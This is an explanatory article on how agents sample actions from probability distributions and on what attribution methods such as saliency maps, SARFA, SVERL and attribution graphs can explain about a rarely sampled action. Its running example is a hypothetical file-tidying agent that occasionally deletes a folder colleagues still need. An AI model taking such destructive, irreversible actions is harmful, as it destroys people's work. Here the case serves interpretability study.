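# Explaining stochastic policies when actions are sampled

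## How does an agent's action come from a probability distribution?

A stochastic policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action an agent can take in a given situation. The agent draws one action at random according to these probabilities, so more probable actions come up more often. Many machine-learning systems choose actions this way, including programs that play video games, controllers for robot arms, and language models, whose "action" is the next token (a word or piece of a word). When such a system does something odd or harmful, people want an explanation. Researchers have developed methods to provide one, but most of these explain a number the system computed before the draw, such as the probability of an action, which is different from explaining the action that was drawn.

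### One decision, step by step

The running example is a fictional software agent that tidies a shared drive. It has reached an old folder and can archive it, ask the owner about it, or permanently delete it. Deleting it would be harmful because colleagues still need the files. The numbers in the example are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

The decision starts with an input, which here consists of the folder's name, its dates and the user's instructions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, this input is usually called the state. A neural network turns the state into one raw score per action, called a logit. Logits can be any real numbers and need not add up to a particular total. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that training adjusts the network's outputs,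 and adjusting probabilities directly could make one of them negative. Training can change logits by any amount, because a separate formula then converts them into valid probabilities.

That formula is the softmax. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and a temperature $T > 0$, the probability of action $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to 1. The temperature, T, is a setting outside the network; higher values spread the probability more evenly. Suppose the network gives archiving a logit of 4, asking 2 and deleting −3. At T = 1 the exponentials sum to 62.04, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives the action's probability.

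| Action | Logit | Exponential | Probability at T = 1 | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 4 | 54.60 | 0.880 | 0 to 0.8801 |
| Ask | 2 | 7.39 | 0.119 | 0.8801 to 0.9992 |
| Delete (harmful) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.9992 to 1 |

Chance enters only at this step, when the computer produces a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the action whose stretch of the line contains that number. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per option. If the dart lands at 0.5, the agent archives the folder, and if it lands at 0.9995, the agent deletes it. On average, about one throw in 1,250 results in deletion.

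The sampler is the code that turns the logits into a single action. The network finishes before the sampler starts, so the logits are the same whether the random draw is 0.5 or 0.9995. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so deleting keeps a small probability however low its logit is, unless something else removes it.

### Actions that are numbers

A steering angle or the torque on a robot's joint can take infinitely many values, so a network can't give each one its own logit. The common solution is a Gaussian policy. The network outputs two numbers that describe a bell curve: a mean μ, where the curve is centred, and a standard deviation σ, which measures its width. As Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the action is then

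$$a = \mu + \sigma\,\xi$$

where ξ is random noise from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the network outputs a mean of 2 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the noise comes out at 1.2, the car steers 3.8 degrees. Where the machinery accepts only a limited range, designers often pass the result through a squashing function that maps every number into the interval from −1 to 1. A robot with several joints usually gets one bell curve per joint.

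When an action is continuous, any exact value has probability zero, and only ranges of values can have a positive probability. So we can ask how likely an angle near 3.8 degrees was, or one beyond some limit, but not how likely exactly 3.8 degrees was. A rare action is a draw far out in the tail. The chance of drawing an angle more than three standard deviations above the mean, here above 6.5 degrees, is about 0.00135.

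### Tokens and truncation

A language model repeats the discrete procedure for every token. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes how the network condenses all the preceding text into a vector, a final layer converts that vector into a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The sampler then picks a token and appends it to the text, which becomes the next input.

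Vocabularies are large, so thousands of unsuitable tokens each hold a tiny share of the probability, and together they can hold a noticeable one. Samplers often cut this tail off before the draw. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from those. Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Control the Temperature* (2025) credits top-k to Fan and colleagues (2018) and top-p to Holtzman and colleagues (2020). (It also writes temperature as a multiplier of the logits instead of a divisor, so a higher value there sharpens the distribution. Anyone comparing formulas should check which convention is in use.)

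According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), top-p has an advantage over a fixed k because its set of candidate tokens shrinks and grows with the shape of the distribution. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, k = 40 still includes 39 others, some of them gibberish. It also excludes most of the suitable tokens when hundreds would do equally well.

In the running example, top-k with k = 2 removes deletion and leaves archiving with probability 0.881 and asking with probability 0.119. Top-p with p = 0.95 has the same effect, because the probability of archiving alone is below 0.95 and the two together exceed it. With p = 0.85, only archiving remains. In all three cases, the probability of deleting the folder is exactly zero, although its logit is still −3.

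The order of temperature scaling and truncation also matters. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) points out that top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, since dividing all logits by the same number doesn't change their ranking. Top-p depends on the probabilities, which temperature does change, so applying temperature before truncation can keep a different set of tokens than applying it afterward.

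The sampler is separate from the network, so its settings can be changed without running the network again. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how language models pick numbers, stored the logits from a single pass through the network and reused them for 29 sampler configurations. One configuration always took the top token, and the other 28 combined seven temperatures with four truncation settings. For each combination, the study rescaled the logits by the temperature, applied top-k and then top-p, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A number may take several tokens, and temperature acts on each token's logits separately, so the study had to recompute the number's probability position by position instead of rescaling its overall probability.

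### Mode, mean and entropy

People usually summarize an action distribution in one of a few ways. The mode, or greedy action, is the most probable action, which in the example is archiving. Always taking it is called greedy decoding, which *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats as a limiting case in which one option holds all the probability. The mean action is the average of the possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. It exists only for numerical actions, since there is no average of archiving a folder and deleting it. For a bell curve, the mean and the mode are the same.

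Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. It builds on the surprise of an outcome, $-\ln p$, which is small for likely outcomes and large for unlikely ones: 0.13 for archiving, 2.13 for asking and 7.13 for deleting. Entropy is the average surprise,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and comes to 0.37 in the example. The lowest possible value is 0, for a greedy choice, and the highest with three actions is ln 3, or 1.10, when all are equally likely. For a Gaussian policy the formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \ln\sigma$, so the entropy depends on the width of the curve and not on where it sits. Santana's figures are 2.52 for a standard deviation of 3 and 3.03 for a standard deviation of 5.

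Entropy is a poor guide to rare actions. Deletion has by far the highest surprise of the three actions, but because its probability is 0.0008, it adds only 0.006 to the entropy. Truncating the distribution to exclude deletion would lower the entropy from 0.372 to 0.365.

### Why designers build chance in

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try different actions, but a deterministic policy returns the same action every time for a given input, so the agent never finds out what the alternatives would have earned. One remedy, called ε-greedy, is to have the agent ignore its policy and act at random with some small probability ε. Jaeger and Geiger note that this works poorly where a random action can be catastrophic, because the agent then seldom survives long enough to see anything far from its starting point. A policy that outputs a distribution can learn how much randomness is tolerable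 in each situation.

On its own, training tends to concentrate probability on whatever has worked so far, sometimes too early. Many algorithms therefore add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its distribution spread out. In soft actor-critic, a popular method for continuous control, the quantity to maximise at each step is the reward plus α times the policy's entropy. Jaeger and Geiger mention that the bonus also encourages equal probability for equally good actions. They call α a "temperature", as is customary in that literature, but it is a weight in the training objective, not the T in the softmax.

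The two temperatures share some mathematics. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* derives both greedy decoding and temperature sampling from one optimisation problem, which balances the expected score of the chosen token against a regularising term. If that term is T times the entropy, the solution is the softmax. In the example at T = 1, the softmax distribution has an expected logit of 3.76 and an entropy of 0.37, for a total of 4.13. Always archiving has an expected logit of 4 and an entropy of 0, for a lower total of 4.

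Whether an agent should keep sampling actions after training depends on the task. Jaeger and Geiger report that practitioners often switch to the mean or the most probable action then. Santana gives an example from CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. Scores varied widely during training, when actions were sampled. When the trained policies always took the most probable action, every episode reached the full 500 steps, across 30 episodes for each of 30 training runs.

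Language models mostly sample instead, because users want varied text and greedy text can have its own problems. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on hard mathematical and reasoning tasks. More recently, providers have stopped letting developers control the temperature. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation states that the system ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to delete these parameters from their code. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error if a request changes any of them. Outside investigators can therefore no longer make such a model greedy to see what it does without random sampling. Anthropic adds that temperature 0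 never ensured identical outputs on its earlier models.

### Where else chance enters

Sampling is one source of chance in what an agent does, and the input it receives is another. In Lunar Lander, another standard exercise, each episode begins with a random push on the spacecraft. The agent on the shared drive might encounter a folder with a misleading name or a badly phrased request. The environment's response is also uncertain. Santana describes a simple world in which an agent that chooses to move reaches its destination with probability 0.8 and slips back with probability 0.2. On the shared drive, a deletion may fail because the server is busy.

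A complete run of an agent, called a rollout, mixes all of these sources, and each calls for a different remedy. If the agent deleted the folder because its name was misleading, the network may have given deletion a high probability, and the fault lies in how it interprets names. If the agent chose to archive the files and a server error destroyed them, the policy did not cause the loss. The sampler's draw becomes the main thing to explain only when deletion was improbable on that input and the agent chose it anyway. The sources also interact over time, because a token drawn by chance early in a text becomes part of the input for every later token.

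### What an explanation can be about

The most common tool for explaining a network's output is attribution, which scores how much each feature of the input contributed to some chosen quantity. Basic attribution methods either perturb the input or take a gradient. A perturbation method changes part of the input, for example by blanking out the date on which someone last opened the folder, then runs the network again and records how much the quantity changes. A gradient measures how fast the quantity changes as each feature changes by a tiny amount, and the procedure used to train the network can also compute it.

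Either way, whoever explains the action must first choose which quantity to explain, called the explanatory target, and the choice affects the answer. Suppose that blanking out the date lowers the logit for deleting from −3 to −5 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The date's score is 2 if the target is the logit, as large as the gap between the logits for archiving and asking, but 0.0007 if the target is the probability of deleting.

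Suppose the agent has deleted the folder. The input, the trained network and the sampler's settings explain why deletion had a probability of 0.0008, rather than zero or 0.3, and attribution can help show how. To explain why the agent deleted the folder this time, when the same probabilities would have led it to archive the folder 88 times out of 100, we must also include the random number, which happened to fall above 0.9992.

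## What do attribution methods for policies explain?

Many papers on explaining reinforcement learning try to explain single actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by what they explain: an agent's whole policy, a sequence of steps, or one action in one situation. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) combined three such surveys and counted 105 papers about single actions. It gives an example of the question these papers address, which is why an agent chose a certain action at timestep 82 of episode 137. If the agent samples its actions, this question is about one draw. Most methods instead explain a number that the network computes, and different methods explain different numbers.

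### Saliency maps of the whole policy

A saliency map colours each part of an input according to how much it matters to the network. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari video games. They blur a small patch of the screen, run the network again and compare the new logits with the original ones. The patch's score is

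$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (z_a - z'_a)^2$$

where $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$ on the original screen and $z'_a$ is its logit on the blurred one. Repeating this across the screen produces the map. A companion map does the same for the network's estimate of future reward.

The method therefore explains the full set of logits. Some later papers restate the formula with probabilities instead of logits, but Greydanus and colleagues preferred logits because they gave sharper maps. This choice matters a great deal for rare actions.

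The formula doesn't include the action the agent took. On the shared drive, the map for a folder would be the same whether the agent archived or deleted it. A high score also doesn't imply that a feature influences the agent's choices. If blanking out the owner's name raised all three logits by 2, the score would be ½(4 + 4 + 4) = 6, but every probability would stay the same because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

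Such maps can still suggest things that are hard to see by watching an agent play. In Pong, the agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the agent lined up this shot, its own paddle was bright on the map and the ball was not. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this one predictable opponent.

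### SARFA and the best move

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) objects that maps of the whole policy highlight things unrelated to the action being explained. One example is a chess position in which White's best move is a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen changes the expected result of every move, so earlier methods mark White's queen as important, although it plays no part in the trap.

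Their alternative is called SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It starts from Q-values, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The action to explain, $\hat a$, is the one with the highest Q-value. For each feature, the analyst removes the feature to get an altered state $s'$ and measures how far the chosen action loses its lead:

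$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

Removing White's queen lowers all the Q-values by about the same amount, so $\Delta p$ is close to zero and the queen drops off the map. Some features matter mainly to other actions, and a further term reduces their scores. It applies a softmax to every action except the chosen one and compares the result before and after the removal:

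$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'\neq \hat a} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s',\cdot)\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s,\cdot)\big)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. K is therefore 1 if the removal leaves the other actions' relative standing alone, and it falls towards 0 as that standing changes. The feature's score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

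$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

The softmax in the formula puts expected rewards on a common scale, and the agent does not sample its actions from the resulting P. Puri and colleagues assume that the agent always plays the action with the highest expected reward, and their main chess agent, the search program Stockfish, does not sample its moves. A SARFA map explains why the best action stood out from the alternatives.

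In a test of whether the maps help people, forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 worked on fifteen chess puzzles. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods. The third method, by Iyer and colleagues (2018), uses only the change in the chosen action's Q-value.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
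| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Compared with having no map, players did better with SARFA and worse with either of the other two methods. (Puri and colleagues describe the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than none, but the figures they report show the opposite.) A map with an unsuitable target can evidently mislead people. The study tested whether maps point people towards a strong move in puzzles that have one right answer, which is quite different from explaining a weak move that an agent made by chance.

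### SVERL and the credit for a probability

SARFA removes one feature at a time, which Puri and colleagues list among its limitations. Suppose a folder's name and its age are each enough to make the agent archive it. Removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, even though together they determine the choice. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, avoid this problem by adding the features one by one in every possible order and averaging the difference each one makes.

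Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply this idea to agents under the name SVERL. They distinguish three explanatory targets: behaviour (how the agent acts), outcomes (the return it can expect from acting that way) and predictions (estimates of that return). For behaviour with discrete actions, the target is the probability of one action in one state. If F is the set of all features and $v(C)$ is the action's probability when the agent knows only the features in the set C, the contribution of feature $i$ is

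$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

A policy network expects a complete input, so someone has to decide what $v(C)$ means when features are missing. Beechey and colleagues take all the states that the agent visits, keep those that match the known features, and average the action's probability over them, giving more weight to states that the agent visits more often. They prove that the resulting contributions are the only ones to satisfy four axioms:

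- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the action's probability with all features known, minus its probability with none known.
- Linearity: if an agent follows one policy with probability α and another the rest of the time, a feature's contribution is the same weighted mix of its contributions to the two policies.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference, whichever other features the agent knows, receive equal contributions.
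- Nullity: a feature that never makes a difference receives zero.

They illustrate the method with a self-driving car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car turns right, then left, and arrives. To explain the right turn, they need the probability of turning right for each set of known features. With no features known, the car could be at either junction, so the probability is 0.5. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the junction, so knowing one or both raises the probability to 1.

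The two features can be added in either order. If the arrow is added first, it raises the probability from 0.5 to 1. If it is added second, the distance has already raised the probability to 1, so the arrow adds nothing. The arrow's contribution is the average, ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25. The distance also contributes 0.25, and together they account for the rise from 0.5 to 1. For turning left, both contributions are −0.25.

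The distance receives half the credit even though the car steers only by the arrows, because 10 miles always appears with a right arrow on this route. Beechey and colleagues mention an alternative that fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. It would give the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0, but the analyst would have to query the policy about signs that never occur, such as a left arrow with 10 miles. The credit therefore depends on an assumption about how to fill in missing features, even when the policy is deterministic.

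In the same example, the attributions depend on the choice of target. When Beechey and colleagues explain the expected return instead of the turn, the arrow and the distance both contribute zero at the first junction, because both routes from it are equally long.

Continuous actions need a target other than the action's probability, since any exact steering angle has probability zero. Beechey and colleagues use the mean of a Gaussian policy and assume that its standard deviation is the same in every state, which is false for many policies. The axioms still hold with the mean in place of the probability. In the earlier example, the car steered 3.8 degrees when the policy's mean was 2. If its average steering over all states is 0, the contributions add up to 2 degrees, regardless of the noise.

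### How a rare action fares

The road-sign car chooses its actions deterministically, and SARFA assumes an agent that does the same. The agent on the shared drive, which deletes the folder with probability 0.0008, shows how these methods treat an improbable action. As before, blanking out the date lowers the logit for deleting by 2. For comparison, we suppose that blanking out the user's instructions lowers the logit for archiving by 2, from 4 to 2. The table gives each feature's score for the action it affects. All of these figures are calculated from the logits, which replace the Q-values in the SARFA formula.

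| Target | Date, for deleting (probability 0.0008) | Instructions, for archiving (probability 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| The action's logit | 2 | 2 |
| Half the squared change in all logits | 2 | 2 |
| The logarithm of the action's probability | 2.00 | 0.57 |
| The action's probability | 0.0007 | 0.38 |
| SARFA score | 0.0014 | 0.55 |
| Half the squared change in all probabilities | 0.0000004 | 0.14 |

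Measured by logits, the date matters as much to deleting as the instructions do to archiving. Measured by SARFA, it matters about 400 times less. The reason is a ceiling in the formula, which becomes visible after rewriting the score as

$$S = 2\,\Delta p \cdot \frac{K}{K+\Delta p}$$

When removing a feature lowers the action's probability, the fraction is at most 1, so the score is at most twice the drop. The drop can't exceed the probability itself, so no feature that makes deletion more likely can score above 0.0016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the map is dark everywhere. Squaring a change in probability makes the score even smaller.

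Gradients of a probability shrink in the same way. At a temperature of 1, the rate at which the probability of action $a$ changes with a feature $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_a}{\partial x} = p_a\left(\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x}-\sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

The part in parentheses is the gradient of $\ln p_a$, so a gradient map of the probability of deleting shows the same pattern as a gradient map of its logarithm, at less than a thousandth of the brightness. Rescaling each map to its own full range of colours would make the pattern visible again but hide that the action was improbable, so anyone who rescales the maps should print the probability next to them.

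Stretching a SARFA map recovers less. When $\Delta p$ is tiny, the fraction in the rewritten formula stays close to 1 unless K is tiny too, so the term that should filter out irrelevant features stops working. If K were 0.1, meaning that removing the feature greatly changes the relative probabilities of the other actions, the score for archiving would fall from 0.55 to 0.16, but the score for deleting would fall by less than 1%. Puri and colleagues show maps for the three best moves in a chess position, so the formula can be applied to moves other than the best one, but for very unlikely actions the score is just close to twice the drop in probability.

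SVERL differs in that its contributions can have opposite signs. Consider a simpler version of the agent that sees only whether a folder's name marks it as temporary and whether the folder has a "keep" label. All four combinations are equally common. The agent deletes temporary folders without the label 60% of the time and any other folder 0.08% of the time. Suppose it now deletes a temporary folder that has the label.

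With no features known, the probability of deletion is 0.1506, the average over the four kinds of folder. Knowing only the name raises it to 0.3004, while knowing the label lowers it to 0.0008, whether or not the name is also known. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives the name a contribution of +0.075 and the label one of −0.225. These add up to −0.15, as the efficiency axiom requires. They explain why the probability of deletion was so low, but not the step from that probability to an actual deletion.

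These contributions take a lot of computation because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, and each set requires an average over all states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train networks to estimate both $v(C)$ and the contributions. They prove that the best possible estimator recovers the exact values. However, training minimises squared errors in probability, with equal weight on every action. An estimator of $v(C)$ that always returns zero for an action with probability 0.0008 has a squared error of 0.00000064, while an error of just 0.01 in the probability of archiving gives a squared error more than 150 times as large. An estimator that falls short of the optimum may therefore be useless for rare actions even if it is accurate for common ones.

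### Tokens, logits and attribution graphs

In a language model, the features are the earlier tokens or components inside the network, and the simplest target is the logit of one token. As in reinforcement learning, this target works whatever the token's probability, but it also gives credit to components that raise every token's logit equally and so don't affect which token is sampled.

Taking the difference between two logits removes that problem, because equal shifts cancel. If we treat the three actions as tokens, the logit for deleting minus the logit for archiving is −7. At a temperature of 1, this difference is the logarithm of the odds of deleting rather than archiving. The date adds 2 to it, and so multiplies those odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. That factor would be the same if deletion were a million times rarer. The analyst has to choose which alternative to compare with deleting,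 and the answer may be different if it is asking instead of archiving. The difference is also computed before sampling, so it stays at −7 even when truncation rules deletion out.

Attribution graphs trace the route from input to output in more detail. *Circuit Tracing* introduced them in 2025 for an 18-layer language model. The method replaces the network's multi-layer perceptrons with transcoders. Researchers train each transcoder to imitate the part it replaces while using only a few active features at a time, which makes it easier to interpret. The analyst then freezes the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at the values they took on one prompt, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. The model becomes linear around that prompt, so each feature's influence on later features and on the output logits reduces to a product of known quantities. The nodes of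 the resulting graph are input tokens, features and output logits.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes attribution graphs as partially revealing how a model came to "decide on a particular output". A graph can do this for a sampled token only if that token has a node, and giving every token in the vocabulary a node would be impractical. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives nodes to the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, or to the ten most probable tokens, whichever is fewer. In the shared-drive example, archiving and asking together hold more than 99.9% of the probability, so deletion gets no node. If the agent deletes the folder, the graph shows how the network computed the logits for archiving and asking, not for the action it took.

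When the 95% rule sets the number of nodes, tokens without a node hold at most 5% of the probability, so up to one sampled token in twenty would be missing from its own graph. That share can be much larger when the limit of ten nodes applies. If a thousand tokens were equally likely, ten nodes would cover 1% of the probability. Both cut-offs can be changed, and an analyst who knows which token was sampled can start from its logit instead.

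Other versions use different targets. *ADAG* (2026), a system that automatically labels the parts of such graphs, scores neurons by their effect on the sum of the k highest logits. With k = 2, a neuron that raises the logit for archiving by 1 and lowers the logit for asking by 1 would score zero because the sum stays the same, even though the neuron raises the probability of archiving from 0.88 to 0.98. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) prunes its graphs to the features that carry 80% of the effect on the final logit, so the graphs don't fully explain even that logit.

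### Patterns of behaviour as targets

Some recent work explains a policy's overall behaviour instead of its single actions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that works well, except that it plays Europe's "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of requests. They argue that we should explain how often the song comes up, not why it was played on any one occasion, when it is a perfectly good choice. They define a behaviour measure as any function that turns a policy into a single number, with higher values for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. Their examples average some function of the policy's output over a fixed set of situations. To measure a simulated car's tendency to crash, they chose six situations in which an action led to a collision two steps later, and averaged the probabilities of those actions.

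This target suits a stochastic policy because it depends on the action probabilities and doesn't require running the agent. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could explain such a measure, including SVERL and a method by Hu and colleagues (2025) that traces an action's log-probability back to individual training records. They leave the implementation to others.

A behaviour measure can be as insensitive to rare actions as a saliency map. To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, Rachum and colleagues suggest using the difference between the two actions' probabilities. Blanking out the date changes the difference between the probabilities of deleting and archiving by 0.0013, but changes the difference between their logits by 2. Their definition permits any function of the policy, so an investigator who cares about rare deletions could average the log-odds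 instead. The music example is also limited because, unlike a single play of a song, a single deletion does damage, and people will ask about that one occasion.

Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, attribute a single action to a larger behaviour. They divide recordings of agents into recurring behaviours, such as crossing lava or approaching a goal, and train a separate imitator on each. When actions are discrete, they compare the policy's whole distribution with each imitator's and pick the closest match. The drawn action doesn't affect this comparison, in which deletion would have a weight of 0.0008. When actions are continuous, they compare the action with each imitator's prediction, so if the policy samples, the random draw can change the explanation. For example, the car's 3.8 degrees might match a "turning"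 behaviour, although its mean of 2 degrees would match "staying in lane".

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) combine Shapley values with a simple stand-in for the policy, such as a decision tree. They run a trained agent for 1,000 episodes, record its action in each state, and fit the tree to predict those actions. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the trees for two of the three agents scored almost exactly as well as the agents themselves. The third agent took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. Its Shapley values were negligible, and its tree was a single leaf predicting that action.

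That agent's rollouts were deterministic. A policy can have the same most probable action in every state while the probabilities of its other actions vary, and a record of greedy actions can't show this variation. Recording sampled actions would capture some of it but would not help much with rare actions. In Qian and colleagues' simplified tree for another agent, one leaf covers 76,141 states and predicts action 7 for all of them, although the agent took a different action in 242. Similarly, a leaf labeled "archive" would not show a deletion that is sampled once in 1,250 draws.

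### Claims that go beyond the map

Even when the target is clear, people tend to infer more from a saliency map than it measures. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about what an agent was doing. These papers made 46 claims. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

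Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations of this kind by changing the game rather than blurring pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side. Saliency maps tend to be bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the bright area should move when the tunnel moves. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the area around the tunnel became dimmer for shifts in one direction and brighter for shifts in the other. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and the paddle, did not restore the pattern.

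In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, ran it backwards or replaced it with random numbers. These changes all reduced the agent's rewards by differing amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The researchers also tested the impression that enemies become brighter as they approach the player. They found no substantial relationship between distance and brightness, either in 1,000 frames of ordinary play or when they moved the enemies themselves.

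Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment. In the shared drive example, if the map highlighted a folder's date, the next step would be to give the agent otherwise identical folders with different dates and measure the probability of deletion for each. This can show that the date influences the probability, but the result would be the same whether or not the agent had deleted the original folder.

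The table lists the target of each method and what its output tells us about an action that the agent has sampled.

| Method | Explanatory target | What we learn about a sampled action |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map by Greydanus and colleagues | All logits together | Which features move the logits; the map is the same for every possible draw |
| SARFA, by Puri and colleagues | The lead of the best action, in expected reward | Why the action stood out, if it was the best one; almost nothing if it was improbable |
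| SVERL for discrete actions, by Beechey and colleagues | The action's probability | Which features raised or lowered its probability |
| SVERL for continuous actions, by Beechey and colleagues | The mean action | Why the distribution was centred where it was; nothing about the noise |
| Attribution to one logit | The token's raw score | Why the score was high or low, including shifts that all tokens share |
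| Attribution to a difference of logits | The log-odds between two tokens | Why one token was more or less likely than a chosen alternative, however rare |
| Attribution graph, with the settings of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | The logits of the most probable tokens | How its logit arose, if it was among those tokens; otherwise nothing |
| Behaviour matching by Rishav and colleagues | The action distribution, or the action itself if continuous | Which known behaviour it resembles; only a continuous draw can change the answer |
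| Behaviour measure by Rachum and colleagues | A number that summarises the policy, usually over many situations | How strongly the policy tends towards such actions |
| Decision tree by Qian and colleagues | The recorded action in each visited state | A rule that predicts the usual action; rare ones count as errors |

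## What can be said about why an unlikely action was taken?

When the agent on the shared drive deletes the folder, attribution can show at most why deletion had a probability of 0.0008. Philosophers of science have long asked whether explaining an event's probability also explains the event, usually with radioactive atoms, coins and diseases as examples. They disagree because they expect different things from an explanation.

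### Must an explanation make its event probable?

Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation was dominant in the mid-twentieth century, held that an explanation must show that its event was to be expected. For events that follow a statistical law, Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, uses an argument with two premises, that things of kind F have property G with probability r and that this thing is an F. Together they support, to degree r, the conclusion that this thing has G. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, repeats one of Hempel's examples, in which John Jones recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, which quickly clears up almost all such infections. The argument works only if r is high, so the theory could not have explained why Jones stayed ill if he had.

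In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Sober interprets Hempel's "high" probability as anything above one half. Archiving the folder, at 0.88, meets that threshold, but deleting it fails under any interpretation of "high". Hempel's theory can therefore explain what the agent usually does but not the harmful action.

Salmon replies that a high probability isn't enough to explain an outcome. A man who regularly takes birth control pills is certain not to become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't become pregnant without them either. Salmon requires the facts cited to be statistically relevant, meaning that they change the probability of the outcome. If the agent archives folders equally often whichever language the user writes in, "the user wrote in English" doesn't explain archiving, however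 often the agent does it. The folder's date does help to explain the deletion, because blanking it out lowers the probability of deletion from 0.0008 to about 0.0001.

Richard Jeffrey had a different objection to Hempel. In a passage quoted in Railton's *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978), Jeffrey prefers to speak of understanding the process, and adds that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". He makes an exception for outcomes so probable that we can treat them as certain. Railton sees no reason for the exception. He imagines a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. If we can explain why it stopped on red, we can explain in the same way why it stopped on black. The wheel can also only stop on red by stopping at one particular place, and each place has a probability of 0.01. Language models pose the same problem for Hempel,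 since almost any long answer, including a good one, is very improbable as an exact sequence of words.

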